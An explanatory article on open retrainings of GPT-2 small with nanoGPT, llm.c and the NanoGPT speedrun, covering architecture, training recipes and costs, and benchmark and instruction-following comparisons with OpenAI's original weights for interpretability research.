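# Open retrainings of GPT-2 small (nanoGPT, llm.c and the NanoGPT speedrun) as subjects for interpretability research

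## What is GPT-2 small, and why would anyone want a replacement for it?

GPT-2 small is a language model with about 124 million parameters, the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. OpenAI trained it and published these parameters, also called weights, in February 2019. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and a program can generate writing by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. It is very weak by current standards, but researchers have long studied it in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which computations a trained network's weights carry out.

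OpenAI published the final weights of GPT-2 small but little of what produced them, so since 2022 hobbyists and researchers have retrained the same design on public text. Those efforts led to the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model of similar quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 77.34 seconds, a figure Yiping Wang gave in a June 2026 post listed on the link aggregator Backlist (*@ypwang61*, 2026). Anyone who trains such a model can keep and publish everything about it, but it is less clear whether the model can replace the original as a subject of study.

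### The model

GPT-2 came in four sizes. Fearing misuse, OpenAI at first released only the smallest, which *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) offered "for researchers to experiment with". The larger versions followed in stages. The accompanying paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, lists the smallest model at 117 million parameters, a figure OpenAI later attributed to a counting error. The correct count is 124 million, but file names and some papers still use 117M for the same model.

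Text enters the model as tokens. The tokenizer starts from the 256 possible byte values and merges frequent neighbouring pairs until it has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, so a common word is usually one token and a rare word several. The model's context, the number of tokens it can handle at once, is up to 1,024, twice that of its predecessor, GPT.

Each token selects a row of 768 numbers from a large table, the embedding matrix. A second table holds one row for each of the 1,024 positions, and the model adds the two rows together. These position embeddings are learned: training sets them like any other weight, with no formula behind them. The sum then passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, made of 12 attention heads (144 in the whole model), and after it a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, with 3,072 hidden units. Ahead of each part stands a LayerNorm, an operation that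 subtracts the mean from a vector, divides by its spread and then applies a learned scale and shift. One more LayerNorm follows the last layer. Writing *x* for the vector at a token position, one layer computes

*x′ = x + attention(LayerNorm(x))*, then *x″ = x′ + MLP(LayerNorm(x′))*.

To make its prediction, the model multiplies the last vector by the same embedding matrix it used at the input. This matrix has 50,257 × 768 entries, or 38.6 million parameters, nearly a third of the model's total. The 12 layers have about 7.1 million each, and the position table has 0.8 million. A separate output matrix would increase the total from about 124 million to about 163 million.

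### The vocabulary of interpretability

The residual stream is the vector of 768 numbers at each token position. Every attention head and MLP takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so the final vector is the sum of the token embedding, the position embedding, 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and some constants. Researchers can therefore estimate how much each term contributed to a prediction, though only approximately, because the last LayerNorm rescales the sum.

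Attention heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token position to another. At each position, a head compares a query vector with the key vectors from that position and earlier ones, converts the similarity scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted sum of value vectors to the residual stream. The query, key and value vectors have only 64 dimensions each. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

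The MLPs process each token position separately. Each layer's MLP computes 3,072 weighted sums of its 768 inputs and passes each sum through GELU, a smooth function that is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. Each GELU output is the activation of one neuron, and the model has 36,864 neurons in total.

Logits are the raw scores, one for each vocabulary entry, that the model turns into probabilities at the end. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which makes it a convenient measure of preference. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should give "Mary" a higher logit than "John". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports an average logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name over 100,000 sentences of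 this type, a probability ratio of about 35 to 1.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that carries out a specific behaviour. Showing that a subset is a circuit requires an intervention, usually knocking out everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues, who traced the name-completion task to a circuit of 26 heads, knocked out a head by replacing its output with its average over comparable sentences. Setting the output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model depend on the average value.

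Activation patching is a more precise intervention of the same kind. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the sentence about Mary and John and a copy with three unrelated names. They then replace one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and recompute everything downstream. If the logit difference falls sharply, that component carried information needed for the task.

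Another difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers address this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the first network's activations. It rewrites each activation vector *x* as a sum *f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …* over a large dictionary of directions *d*, usually many more than 768, and a training penalty keeps nearly all the coefficients *f* at zero. The directions are called features, and researchers hope each one stands for something a person can name.

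### Why this model

Researchers study GPT-2 small partly because of its size. At four bytes per parameter, the weights take up half a gigabyte, and the model runs on a laptop. An exhaustive experiment, such as patching each of the 144 heads in turn over hundreds of sentences, takes very little compute. The weights are also free to download. The model's page on the hosting site Hugging Face, *GPT-2*, showed about 10.1 million downloads in one month of mid-2026, though most surely had nothing to do with interpretability.

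The model is also capable enough to be worth explaining. On the Children's Book Test, where a reader picks a missing word from ten candidates, Radford and colleagues reported that it scored 87.65% on common nouns without any training on the test's material, above the previous record of 85.7%. On LAMBADA, which requires the last word of a long passage, it scored 46%, well short of the 59% record at the time. In the experiment with the two names, it ranked the right one higher in 99.3% of cases. Toy networks with one or two layers mostly lack this ordinary competence with English, and Wang and colleagues chose the model with that gap in mind. They thought most earlier work either explained simple behaviours in small models or described complicated behaviours in larger ones "with broad strokes".

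### What OpenAI did not release

The training text is the most obvious gap. OpenAI built a collection called WebText from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma, Reddit's approval points. The version used for GPT-2 stops at December 2017, excludes Wikipedia and contains slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI published neither the collection nor the code that generated it, and part of the cleaning relied on undisclosed rules of thumb. OpenAI did publish 250,000 documents from WebText's test set, which are useful for testing the model on text similar to its training data, but the model never trained on them. A researcher who finds a neuron that fires on some odd string cannot look up how often that string occurred in training.

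OpenAI also published only the final weights of each model. Without checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), researchers cannot study how a circuit formed in the original model. Nor did OpenAI release a second run of GPT-2 small with a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the initial weights. Comparing two such runs would help separate properties that result from the design and data from those that arose by chance. The three larger GPT-2 models cannot replace a second run, because they differ from GPT-2 small in size as well as in their random start.

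The published training recipe is also incomplete. Radford and colleagues gave the batch size (512) and a rule for scaling down the initial weights in deeper models. They tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by hand for each model on a held-out 5% of WebText, but did not publish the values. OpenAI never disclosed how long it trained the models either, as Hugging Face notes on its GPT-2 page. The training length matters because all four models were still improving on held-out text when OpenAI stopped training them.

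### Two kinds of substitute

A faithful retraining keeps GPT-2 small's architecture, apart from small implementation details, and trains it from scratch on public data. Andrej Karpathy's *nanoGPT*, from the end of 2022, does this on OpenWebText, a public imitation of WebText. His later llm.c uses FineWeb, a large filtered web crawl, as Willison noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (2024). Anyone who runs either codebase chooses the seed, knows the training text and can save as many checkpoints as disk space allows.

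Speedrun models differ in architecture from GPT-2 because the competition's rules allow it. Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues (2024), who run the contest in their repository *modded-nanogpt*, forbid changes to the stream of training and validation text and to certain compiler settings. They also require an average validation loss (prediction error on held-out text) of 3.28 or less on FineWeb. Otherwise, they write, "anything and everything is fair game". By the autumn of 2025, entrants had changed most of GPT-2's layout. The right-hand column below combines the repository's record list with *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a 2025 post by one of the record-holders.

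| Part | GPT-2 small and faithful retrainings | Speedrun model, autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Position information | A learned vector per position, added at the input | Rotary embeddings, which turn queries and keys by an angle that depends on position |
| MLP activation function | GELU | Squared ReLU: zero for negative inputs, the square of positive ones |
| Input and output matrices | One shared matrix | Two separate matrices |
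| Attention layers | 12 | 10 |
| Reach of attention | Every earlier token in the context | After training, the last 768 tokens in eight layers and the last 2,560 in two |
| Routes between layers | Residual stream only | Residual stream plus skip connections that bypass layers |

Some of these changes affect the components that interpretability researchers study. Wang and colleagues found that heads 2.2 and 4.11 in the original model attend mainly to the previous token, and that other heads use their output. The speedrun's record-holders noticed that attention is an inefficient way to look back one token. They added an operation that takes little compute and mixes a little of the previous token's embedding, about 7% on average, into each token before the first layer. This reduces the training pressure on the attention layers to form such heads.

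### Taking over and carrying over

Whether a retrained model can replace GPT-2 small involves two separate questions. The first is whether it can serve as a research subject, which depends on whether it behaves enough like the original, whether existing software works on it, and whether results about it would interest other researchers. The second is whether findings carry over, so that a mechanism found in the original also exists in the new model. A retrained model could be a good research subject even if none of the old findings held in it, but researchers would then have to redo the old work. That outcome would also suggest that some of what people learned from GPT-2 small was true only of a single training run in 2019.

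To check whether a finding about head 9.6 carries over to another model, researchers have to look for a head that does the same job, wherever it sits. Before training, the 12 heads of a layer differ only in their random initial weights. Swapping two heads along with their weights leaves the function the model computes unchanged, and the same is true of the neurons in an MLP. Each layer's heads therefore have 12 factorial, or about 479 million, equivalent orderings, and there is no reason to expect a new seed to reproduce the old one. Matching heads by function takes judgement, because a second model might have the same kinds of heads in different numbers, or in earlier or later layers, and researchers have to decide how much can differ before it no longer counts as the same mechanism.

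## How do nanoGPT and llm.c retrain GPT-2 small, and what does it cost?

nanoGPT and llm.c are programs by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, that train GPT-2 small from random weights on public text. nanoGPT took about four days on eight data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) when it came out at the end of 2022, and llm.c took 90 minutes in May 2024. By 2026 a hobbyist had put the same architecture through four times as much text as llm.c for $27. The two programs train the model in nearly the same way, and Karpathy went through the procedure line by line in a four-hour lecture of June 2024, *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (124M)*.

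OpenAI never published some of GPT-2's training settings, so Andrej Karpathy took them from the 2020 paper on GPT-3, a much larger successor with almost the same architecture. The retrained models therefore combine GPT-2's design with GPT-3's settings and a different collection of text. If one of them behaves differently from the original, the cause could be the settings, the text or the random start.

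### From web pages to batches

The first script downloads a text collection and runs GPT-2's tokenizer over it, which turns each document into a list of tokens, whole numbers between 0 and 50,256. The lecture's script puts the highest number in front of every document as a marker, so that the model can learn where one document ends and the next begins. Each token fits in two bytes, so 10 billion tokens take up about 20 gigabytes. The script splits them into files of 100 million tokens and keeps the first file for validation.

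At each training step, the model reads a batch of 1,024-token sequences and predicts the next token at every position, so each sequence supplies 1,024 predictions. The correct answers are the same sequence shifted by one token. In the lecture, eight GPUs each process 64 sequences per step, for a total of 512 sequences, or 524,288 tokens. Radford and colleagues gave the same batch size of 512 for the original. A GPU with less memory can process the batch in smaller pieces and add up the gradients before updating the weights. nanoGPT uses 40 pieces of 12 sequences each, or 491,520 tokens per step.

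nanoGPT starts each training sequence at a random point in the text, so its seed determines the order of the text as well as the initial weights. The lecture's program reads the files from beginning to end in the same order every time, so a researcher can attribute differences between runs with different seeds to the initial weights.

### One training step

The initial weights are random numbers close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for most matrices and a smaller one for matrices whose output is added to the residual stream. The model converts its logits at each position into probabilities, and the loss is the average of *−ln p* over all positions in the batch, where *p* is the probability given to the token that actually came next. An untrained model should spread its probability about evenly over the vocabulary, which gives a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82. Karpathy used this value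 to check his code, and his untrained model had a loss of about 11.

The program then works backwards through the network to compute the gradient, which shows for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Before updating the weights, the program computes the gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of the squares of its 124 million entries. If the length is more than 1, the program scales the whole gradient down to length 1. This step, called gradient clipping, prevents a single unusual batch from changing the weights too much. In a short demonstration on Shakespeare's plays, the length was near 30 at the first step and later settled below 1.

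An optimizer called AdamW turns the gradient into a change in the weights. For each weight *w* with gradient *g*, it keeps two running averages, *m* and *v*. Leaving out a small correction for the fact that both start at zero, one update is

*m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g*

*v ← 0.95 v + 0.05 g²*

*w ← w − η × (m / (√v + ε) + 0.1 w)*

Here *η* is the learning rate and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the division by √*v*, weights with small gradients change by about as much per step as weights with large gradients. The term 0.1*w* is weight decay, which moves weights slightly towards zero at every step. The program applies it to matrices, including the embeddings, but not to the LayerNorm scales or the biases, which are constants that many layers add to their output.

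The learning rate changes during the run. It climbs in a straight line from almost zero to 0.0006 over the first 715 steps, because GPT-3's warmup lasted 375 million tokens and 375 million divided by 524,288 is about 715. It then falls along half a cosine wave to a tenth of its peak. At step *t* of a run with *T* steps,

*η(t) = 0.00006 + 0.00054 × ½ (1 + cos(π (t − 715) / (T − 715)))*.

nanoGPT uses the same peak and the same floor, but its warmup lasts 2,000 steps. Karpathy thinks that these inherited settings are too cautious, because people working with a related codebase had almost tripled the learning rate and trained faster.

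He also enlarged the vocabulary from 50,257 entries to 50,304. GPUs do matrix arithmetic in blocks whose sizes are powers of two, and 50,304 is 128 × 393, so the larger matrix divides evenly into blocks. This cut the time per step on one GPU from about 96.5 to 93 milliseconds. The 47 extra rows correspond to no token, and the model learns during training to give them almost no probability. Anyone loading the trained weights into software that expects 50,257 rows has to remove the extra ones.

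### nanoGPT's run on OpenWebText

*reproducing gpt2*, a third-party guide to nanoGPT, lists 8,009,762 training documents in OpenWebText, close to the number OpenAI reported for WebText. These documents contain 9.04 billion tokens. nanoGPT trains for 600,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each, about 295 billion tokens in all, or about 33 passes through the text. According to the *nanoGPT* README, this takes about four days on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each and ends at a validation loss of about 2.85.

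By default, nanoGPT also leaves out the biases, which removes about 102,000 parameters, less than 0.1% of the total. Having fewer constants makes it slightly easier to split the residual stream into contributions from each head and MLP, but a strict comparison with the original GPT-2 has to account for the missing biases.

Karpathy's nanoGPT README gives no price for the GPT-2 small run, but it would cost roughly $1,300 at the rate of his May 2024 llm.c run. The nanoGPT run takes four days on eight GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours, and the llm.c run cost about $1.67 per GPU-hour on a version of the A100 with more memory.

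### FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu

Most later retrainings use FineWeb or its offshoot FineWeb-Edu. Hugging Face built FineWeb from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. The pipeline extracts the main text from each page, keeps the pages that a language classifier identifies as English, and removes those with signs of poor quality, such as heavy repetition. It also removes near-duplicates. FineWeb has about 18.5 trillion tokens, far more than a model this small needs, so Hugging Face also offers a random sample of about 10 billion.

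FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational content. Hugging Face had Meta's language model Llama 3 70B score several hundred thousand pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching. Hugging Face then trained a small classifier to imitate those scores, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept pages that scored 3 or more. FineWeb-Edu also has a 10-billion-token sample.

The two samples contain noticeably different text. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 28*, the blogger Thomas found that the first page in the FineWeb sample was a forum post about soap-opera spoilers, and the first in FineWeb-Edu was an essay on independence in Jane Austen's novels. Both datasets rely on automatic filters, whereas WebText relied on Reddit users' votes. Karpathy also noted that FineWeb-Edu is all English, with little mathematics or code, and guessed that the original model may have used some of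 its capacity on other languages, mathematics or code.

### llm.c's 90-minute run

llm.c does the same job as nanoGPT in about 4,000 lines of C and CUDA, Nvidia's language for programming its GPUs, without the general-purpose library PyTorch. The *llm.c* repository also includes a reference version in PyTorch, which is a lightly modified nanoGPT. In his lecture Karpathy ran the two side by side on one GPU each. They printed identical losses at each step, and the C version processed about 223,000 tokens a second against 185,000 for PyTorch.

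In May 2024 Karpathy trained GPT-2 small on FineWeb's 10-billion-token sample, using eight 80 GB A100s. Willison noted that the run cost about $20. The final validation loss was about 3.28, which the speedrun's organisers later chose as their target.

Another developer has since come very close to that figure. *gpt2 124m fineweb mojo*, a model page on Hugging Face, describes one pass over the same sample on a single Nvidia GB10, a chip for small desktop machines, with a batch of 524,288 tokens. The loss was 3.2807 after 19,552 steps, or 10.25 billion tokens. The number of steps matches the size of the sample. Thomas counted 10,336,315,397 tokens in its 14,868,862 documents. Adding one marker per document and setting aside 100 million tokens for validation leaves 10,251,184,259, enough for 19,552 full steps.

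llm.c's run was 64 times shorter than nanoGPT's, mostly because it processed 29 times fewer tokens. The remaining factor of about 2.2 came from faster processing, to which both the code and the larger GPUs may have contributed.

The original GPT-2 small probably trained on far more text than llm.c's model, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how much. Karpathy put it at 100 billion tokens in the lecture. Thomas cited a report on an earlier replication that gives OpenAI's training run as 800,000 steps of 512 sequences each, or 419 billion tokens. If either figure is right, llm.c's model trained on between a tenth and a fortieth as many tokens as the original.

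### Cheaper hardware

In the June 2024 lecture, Karpathy switched to the FineWeb-Edu sample. One pass took 19,073 steps and roughly two hours on eight GPUs, including pauses for evaluation. The README of the accompanying code, *build nanoGPT*, gives a shorter time of "~1hr" and a cost of "~$10". He then trained overnight for four passes, about 40 billion tokens in eight hours. The loss rose and fell in a regular pattern, which he suspected came from poor shuffling of the sample. His program made this worse by reading the documents in the same order on each pass.

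Other people have since trained the model on one or two GPUs. *GPT-2 124M Reproduction*, a project log on a site for young programmers, describes a run of about 10 billion FineWeb-Edu tokens that took about seven hours on two RTX 5090 gaming cards and ended at a loss of about 3.10. In *GPT-2 Small (124M)*, submarat trained on the same amount of text in about 13 hours on a single H100, a data-centre GPU. In *Reproducing GPT2 125M*, suzyahyah (2025) trained on OpenWebText with rented GPUs and matched the original on one benchmark but not on others. In *gpt2-muon-124m*, muteptr kept GPT-2's architecture but replaced AdamW with Muon, the optimizer from the speedrun, which shows that Muon can be used without the speedrun's other changes.

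In late 2025 Thomas trained a model in just over 48 hours on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. The card could hold only six sequences at a time and processed about 20,000 tokens a second. Before he sped up his code, he calculated that training on 419 billion tokens would take more than a year. He planned for 3.2 billion instead, following a rule of thumb, based on Google DeepMind research, of about 20 training tokens per parameter. He reported that the model was almost as good as the original. However, it is not quite a faithful retraining, because he gave it separate input and output matrices, which brought it to 163 million parameters.

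Thomas's checkpoints took up 1.9 gigabytes each, but 1.3 of those were AdamW's running averages, which are only needed to resume training. The weights alone were 670 megabytes, and a model with GPT-2's shared matrix needs about 500. Saving the weights of such a model 100 times during a run would take about 50 gigabytes of disk space, which costs little compared with the GPUs.

The cheapest large run, in Zhang's *gpt2-124m-ckpt* (2026), made four passes over 10 billion tokens of DCLM-baseline, another filtered web crawl. It took 76,292 steps and about 13 hours on eight RTX 4090D cards. The 104 GPU-hours cost $27, or about 26 cents each, which is less than a sixth of Karpathy's rate in May 2024. The whole saving came from cheaper hardware, because the run used about twice as many GPU-hours per token as llm.c's did.

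### The runs side by side

The prices in the table cover only the final run, not failed attempts or the time spent preparing the text. The nanoGPT price is the estimate calculated above.

| Run | Text | Tokens processed | Hardware and time | Cost | Final validation loss | Public material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *nanoGPT*, 2022 | OpenWebText | 295 billion | 8 A100s, 4 days | about $1,300 (estimate) | 2.85 | Code |
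| *llm.c*, May 2024 | FineWeb | 10 billion | 8 A100s, 90 minutes | $20 | 3.28 | Code |
| *build nanoGPT*, June 2024 | FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion | 8 GPUs, 2 hours | about $10 | – | Code, sample outputs |
| Thomas, 2025 | FineWeb series | 3.2 billion (planned) | 1 RTX 3090, 48 hours | own computer | – | Code, working notes |
| submarat | FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion | 1 H100, 13 hours | – | – | Code, final weights |
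| *GPT-2 124M Reproduction* | FineWeb-Edu | 10 billion | 2 RTX 5090s, 7 hours | – | 3.10 | Project log |
| *gpt2 124m fineweb mojo* | FineWeb | 10.25 billion | 1 GB10 | – | 3.2807 | Code, model page |
| Zhang, 2026 | DCLM | 40 billion | 8 RTX 4090Ds, 13 hours | $27 | in the training log | Code, final weights, snapshots, logs |

The losses in the table are only comparable between runs that used the same text, because some text is harder to predict and because the loss also depends on how closely the validation text resembles the training text. nanoGPT's loss of 2.85 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 5.8% on average (a geometric mean), while llm.c's 3.28 corresponds to about 3.8%. The original model scores 3.12 on OpenWebText, and after a little further training on that collection it reaches about 2.85, the same as nanoGPT's model. Karpathy therefore treats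 2.85 as the fair baseline. nanoGPT's model also trained on 29 times as many tokens as llm.c's, so part of the gap may well reflect a better model, but we can't tell from the published losses how much is due to the text.

Researchers can download little of the work in the table. Karpathy's three READMEs provide code but no retrained weights, and the starter files for llm.c contain OpenAI's original weights. submarat published final weights in the standard Hugging Face format for GPT-2, after checking that the conversion changed no logit by more than about a millionth. Zhang's weights are in a custom format and need Zhang's code to run, but they are the only ones in the table that come with training logs and with snapshots taken early in training and after each pass through the text. Karpathy's READMEs and Zhang's model page don't give the random seeds, so anyone who wants to repeat one of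 those runs exactly has to look for the seed in the training code.

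## How closely do the retrained models match the original's behaviour?

The best retrained models predict web text about as well as the original GPT-2 small, and they pick sensible sentence endings about as often. They are worse at predicting Wikipedia articles and the last words of passages from novels. One blogger's models have also scored lower than OpenAI's weights in every round of an instruction-following test. The people who trained these models disagree about the reasons, and few have tested their explanations.

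### Loss on the same text

OpenAI's weights have a loss of 3.12 on OpenWebText, against about 2.85 for nanoGPT's model. In the *nanoGPT* README, Karpathy attributes the difference to a "domain gap" between OpenWebText and the unreleased WebText that OpenAI used. Training OpenAI's weights further on OpenWebText removes the difference.

That gap is about as large as the improvement from tripling the model's size. GPT-2 medium, which has nearly three times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, scores 2.84 on the same text. Such a large effect from changing the dataset is surprising, because both datasets consist of pages linked from Reddit and probably share many of them. But OpenAI cleaned WebText partly with rules it never disclosed, so even the same page may look different in the two datasets.

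The further training seems to close the gap fairly quickly, which suggests that much of it comes from features specific to OpenWebText and less from a difference in ability. However, Karpathy wrote only that he trained "for a while", and a long enough run would also teach the model new things. The match at 2.85 shows that the two models predict OpenWebText about equally well on average once both have been trained on it. It doesn't show that nanoGPT's model matches the original weights, which score 3.12 and are the ones researchers study.

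Retrained models have the same advantage on other collections. On FineWeb-Edu, the original scores about 3.29. The model page *gpt2-124m-fineweb* lists 3.08 after training on 7.3 billion tokens of that text, and muteptr reached 2.97 with the Muon optimizer. muteptr warns that this is a "home-field" comparison, because GPT-2 never trained on FineWeb-Edu. However, Saha reports a score of 3.40, worse than the original, after two and a half hours of training.

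The choice of validation text also affects the measured loss. muteptr first published a loss of 2.99, measured on 10.5 million tokens, and later corrected it to 2.965, measured for the same model on the full 100 million. Two published losses that differ by 0.02 may therefore come from equally good models.

### HellaSwag, LAMBADA and WikiText

Benchmarks avoid part of this problem because none of these models was deliberately trained on them. HellaSwag has 10,042 questions, each with a short description of an everyday situation and four possible endings. The evaluation program adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to each ending's tokens, usually divides by the ending's length, and takes the ending with the highest score as the model's answer. Random guessing would score 25%.

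LAMBADA has 5,153 passages from novels, chosen so that people can guess the last word after reading the whole passage but not after reading only the last sentence. The model gets a point if its top prediction is the right word, which is often a name or noun from earlier in the passage.

WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles. Researchers usually score models on it by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Some programs average over words instead of tokens, which gives higher numbers because a word can contain several tokens.

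Zhang tested his model and the original with the same code. So did submarat, in *gpt2 small fineweb edu 10b*, and suzyahyah, who cut the test texts to 512 tokens because the retrained model had not been trained on longer ones. Each cell below gives the retrained model's score, then the original's. Higher is better except for perplexity.

| Retraining | Training text | HellaSwag (%) | LAMBADA (%) | WikiText perplexity |
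|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | DCLM | 32.9 / 34.3 | – | 34.4 / 25.4 |
| submarat | FineWeb-Edu | 29.0 / 31.2 | 18.8 / 30.9 | 54.7 / 37.8 (per word) |
| *gpt2-124m-fineweb* | FineWeb-Edu | 29.7 / 29.6 | 23.2 / 32.6 | – |
| muteptr | FineWeb-Edu | 32.4 / 29.4 | 28.3 / about 33 | – |
| suzyahyah | FineWeb-Edu | 28.8 / 28.7 | lower than the original | 52.1 / 42.5 |

Scores are only comparable within a cell. The original's weights are the same in every row, but their HellaSwag score ranges from 28.7% to 34.3%, a wider spread than any gap between a retrained model and the original. The scoring rule accounts for some of this, since muteptr's model gets 32.4% when the program divides by the ending's length and 29.9% when it doesn't. The LAMBADA scores are also far below the 46% that Radford and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small, so suzyahyah recommends running both models through one program and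 ignoring the published numbers.

On HellaSwag, the retrained models score close to the original. With about 10,000 questions, scores vary by about half a percentage point by chance, so submarat's model is probably slightly worse and muteptr's slightly better. But HellaSwag is not very informative for models this weak, since a score of 30% is only five points above guessing. Zhang notes that both models are clearly above chance on only two of his five multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy (a set of school science questions).

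The differences are much larger on the other two benchmarks, WikiText and LAMBADA. Zhang's WikiText figures correspond to losses of 3.54 for the retrained model and 3.23 for the original, a gap of 0.30, slightly more than the domain gap on OpenWebText. submarat's model gets two-fifths fewer LAMBADA passages right than the original. muteptr's model comes closest to the original's LAMBADA accuracy but is still below it.

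Zhang blames the training text for the WikiText result and denies any "capability gap", but his model page doesn't include a test of this. WebText excluded Wikipedia, so the original's training text gives it no obvious advantage on WikiText. suzyahyah could not tell whether the text or the training settings were responsible. Training length is another possible cause, since the original may have trained on at least ten times as many tokens as Zhang's model.

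There is some evidence that the training text affects these scores. Two of the FineWeb-Edu models score higher than the original on ARC-Easy (43.5% to 39.6% for submarat's and 45.4% to 43.8% for *gpt2-124m-fineweb*), but both score much lower on LAMBADA. An educational collection should contain plenty of the school science that ARC-Easy tests and little of the fiction that LAMBADA uses. However, these models also differ from the original in training length and settings.

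suzyahyah came closer to isolating the text by training one model on OpenWebText and another on FineWeb-Edu. Their loss curves were nearly indistinguishable. The OpenWebText model, whose training text was closer to the original's, scored 27.5% on HellaSwag, further from the original's 28.7% than the FineWeb-Edu model's 28.8%. So text that resembles WebText doesn't guarantee a closer match, at least on this benchmark.

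### Thomas's instruction-following test

The most persistent attempt to explain such a gap is a series of posts that began in mid-2026. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, Thomas tried to find out why his models followed instructions less well than GPT-2 small even when their loss was lower.

Thomas's models are not faithful retrainings. They have a separate output matrix, which brings them to about 163 million parameters, and they generally leave out the biases that GPT-2 uses to compute queries, keys and values. Thomas tried GPT-2's shared matrix in one run, but the loss on his test set rose from 3.692 to 3.874, so he kept the separate one. He trained most of the models on about 3.2 billion tokens of FineWeb.

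Thomas also checked that his runs were repeatable by retraining a model with the same seed on a different machine more than a month later, and the weights were identical to the last bit. Differences between his models therefore come from something he changed. But changing a setting can also alter how the program uses its random numbers, and he worried that this alone might shift the loss.

For the instruction test, Thomas trains each model further on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by a larger language model. He measures the loss on a validation set after each pass through the examples and stops when it rises. The model then answers 110 held-out prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 grades all the models' answers to each prompt together, in shuffled order, giving each a mark out of 100, and a model's score is its average mark.

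In the first round, OpenAI's GPT-2 small scored 26.73 and the best of Thomas's 14 models scored 20.71. The validation loss rose after two passes through the examples for OpenAI's weights and after three to seven for his models. Thomas concluded that OpenAI's training had left the weights closer to a good solution for following instructions.

He added that his loss test had favoured his own models. It used 19.7 million held-out tokens of FineWeb, the dataset most of his models were trained on, and his models were about 30% larger than GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small still had a loss of 3.500, better than 11 of the 14 models.

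#### The bug

While Thomas was preparing a later post, ChatGPT found a mistake in his code. The program was meant to save a copy of the weights after each pass, so that it could go back to the last version before the validation loss rose, but it saved only a reference to the live weights, which kept changing. Every model had therefore answered the prompts after one pass too many. Thomas also noticed that the program had checked only the first five batches of the validation set.

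Thomas fixed both problems and reran everything. GPT-2 small scored 26.11 and his best model 20.72, so the main result held, but the order of his own models changed a lot. One rose from eleventh place to third, although he suspects that he had also tested it with the wrong settings the first time. Three others lost between four and five points. He suggests, with little confidence, that the extra pass may have raised their earlier scores.

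The judge, GPT-5.5, also adds noise because it is stricter on some runs than on others, so Thomas treats a difference of a point or two as meaningless. The gap to GPT-2 small is much larger, at more than five points.

#### The explanations he tried

The first suspected cause of the advantage of OpenAI's weights was dropout, which sets a random fraction of the activations, often 10%, to zero during training so that the model doesn't rely too much on any one of them. Thomas had already trained a model with dropout, and after the bug fix it scored 16.98, against 20.72 for a similar model without it. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that dropout in the main training run did not cause the advantage. The result also fits the recommendation in the title of *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025), which concerns models that see each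 text once.

Thomas then considered text quality. His two FineWeb-Edu models have the worst losses on his test set, 4.13 and 4.17, yet they score 17.10 and 17.28 on instructions, above most of the others. Their training text may have taught them something that helps with answering questions but not with predicting ordinary web pages. Thomas thinks text quality may be part of the explanation, but he can't test this properly without WebText.

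To test training length directly, Thomas trained one new model on 6.4 billion different tokens and another on two passes through his usual 3.2 billion. Each took more than three days. Before starting, he predicted in writing that both would probably have a lower loss than his earlier models (90%) and score higher on instructions (70%), but would still be behind GPT-2 small (90%).

The loss fell as he expected, from 3.419 for his previous best model to about 3.325 for both new ones. Whether a model saw new text or the same text twice made almost no difference. On the instruction test, the new models scored 18.75 and 18.45, against 17.53 for the earlier model with the same design. When he ran the judge again, the scores were 18.45, 19.45 and 18.30. He attributed the improvement to noise.

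| Model | Test loss | Score after the fix | Score in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (OpenAI) | 3.231 | 42.41 | 42.91 |
| GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | 3.500 | 26.11 | 25.66 |
| Thomas, highest score | 3.420 | 20.72 | 20.25 |
| Thomas, with dropout | 3.477 | 16.98 | 16.73 |
| Thomas, with attention biases | 3.419 | 18.12 | 17.53 |
| The same design, 6.4 billion new tokens | 3.325 | – | 18.75 |
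| The same design, two passes over 3.2 billion | 3.326 | – | 18.45 |
| Thomas, FineWeb-Edu | 4.167 | 17.28 | 17.61 |

Thomas rightly called the result inconclusive. If OpenAI made about 42 passes through WebText, as he says, its run was about 65 times as long as his longest ones. We can learn little from doubling the training length about the effect of multiplying it by more than a hundred.

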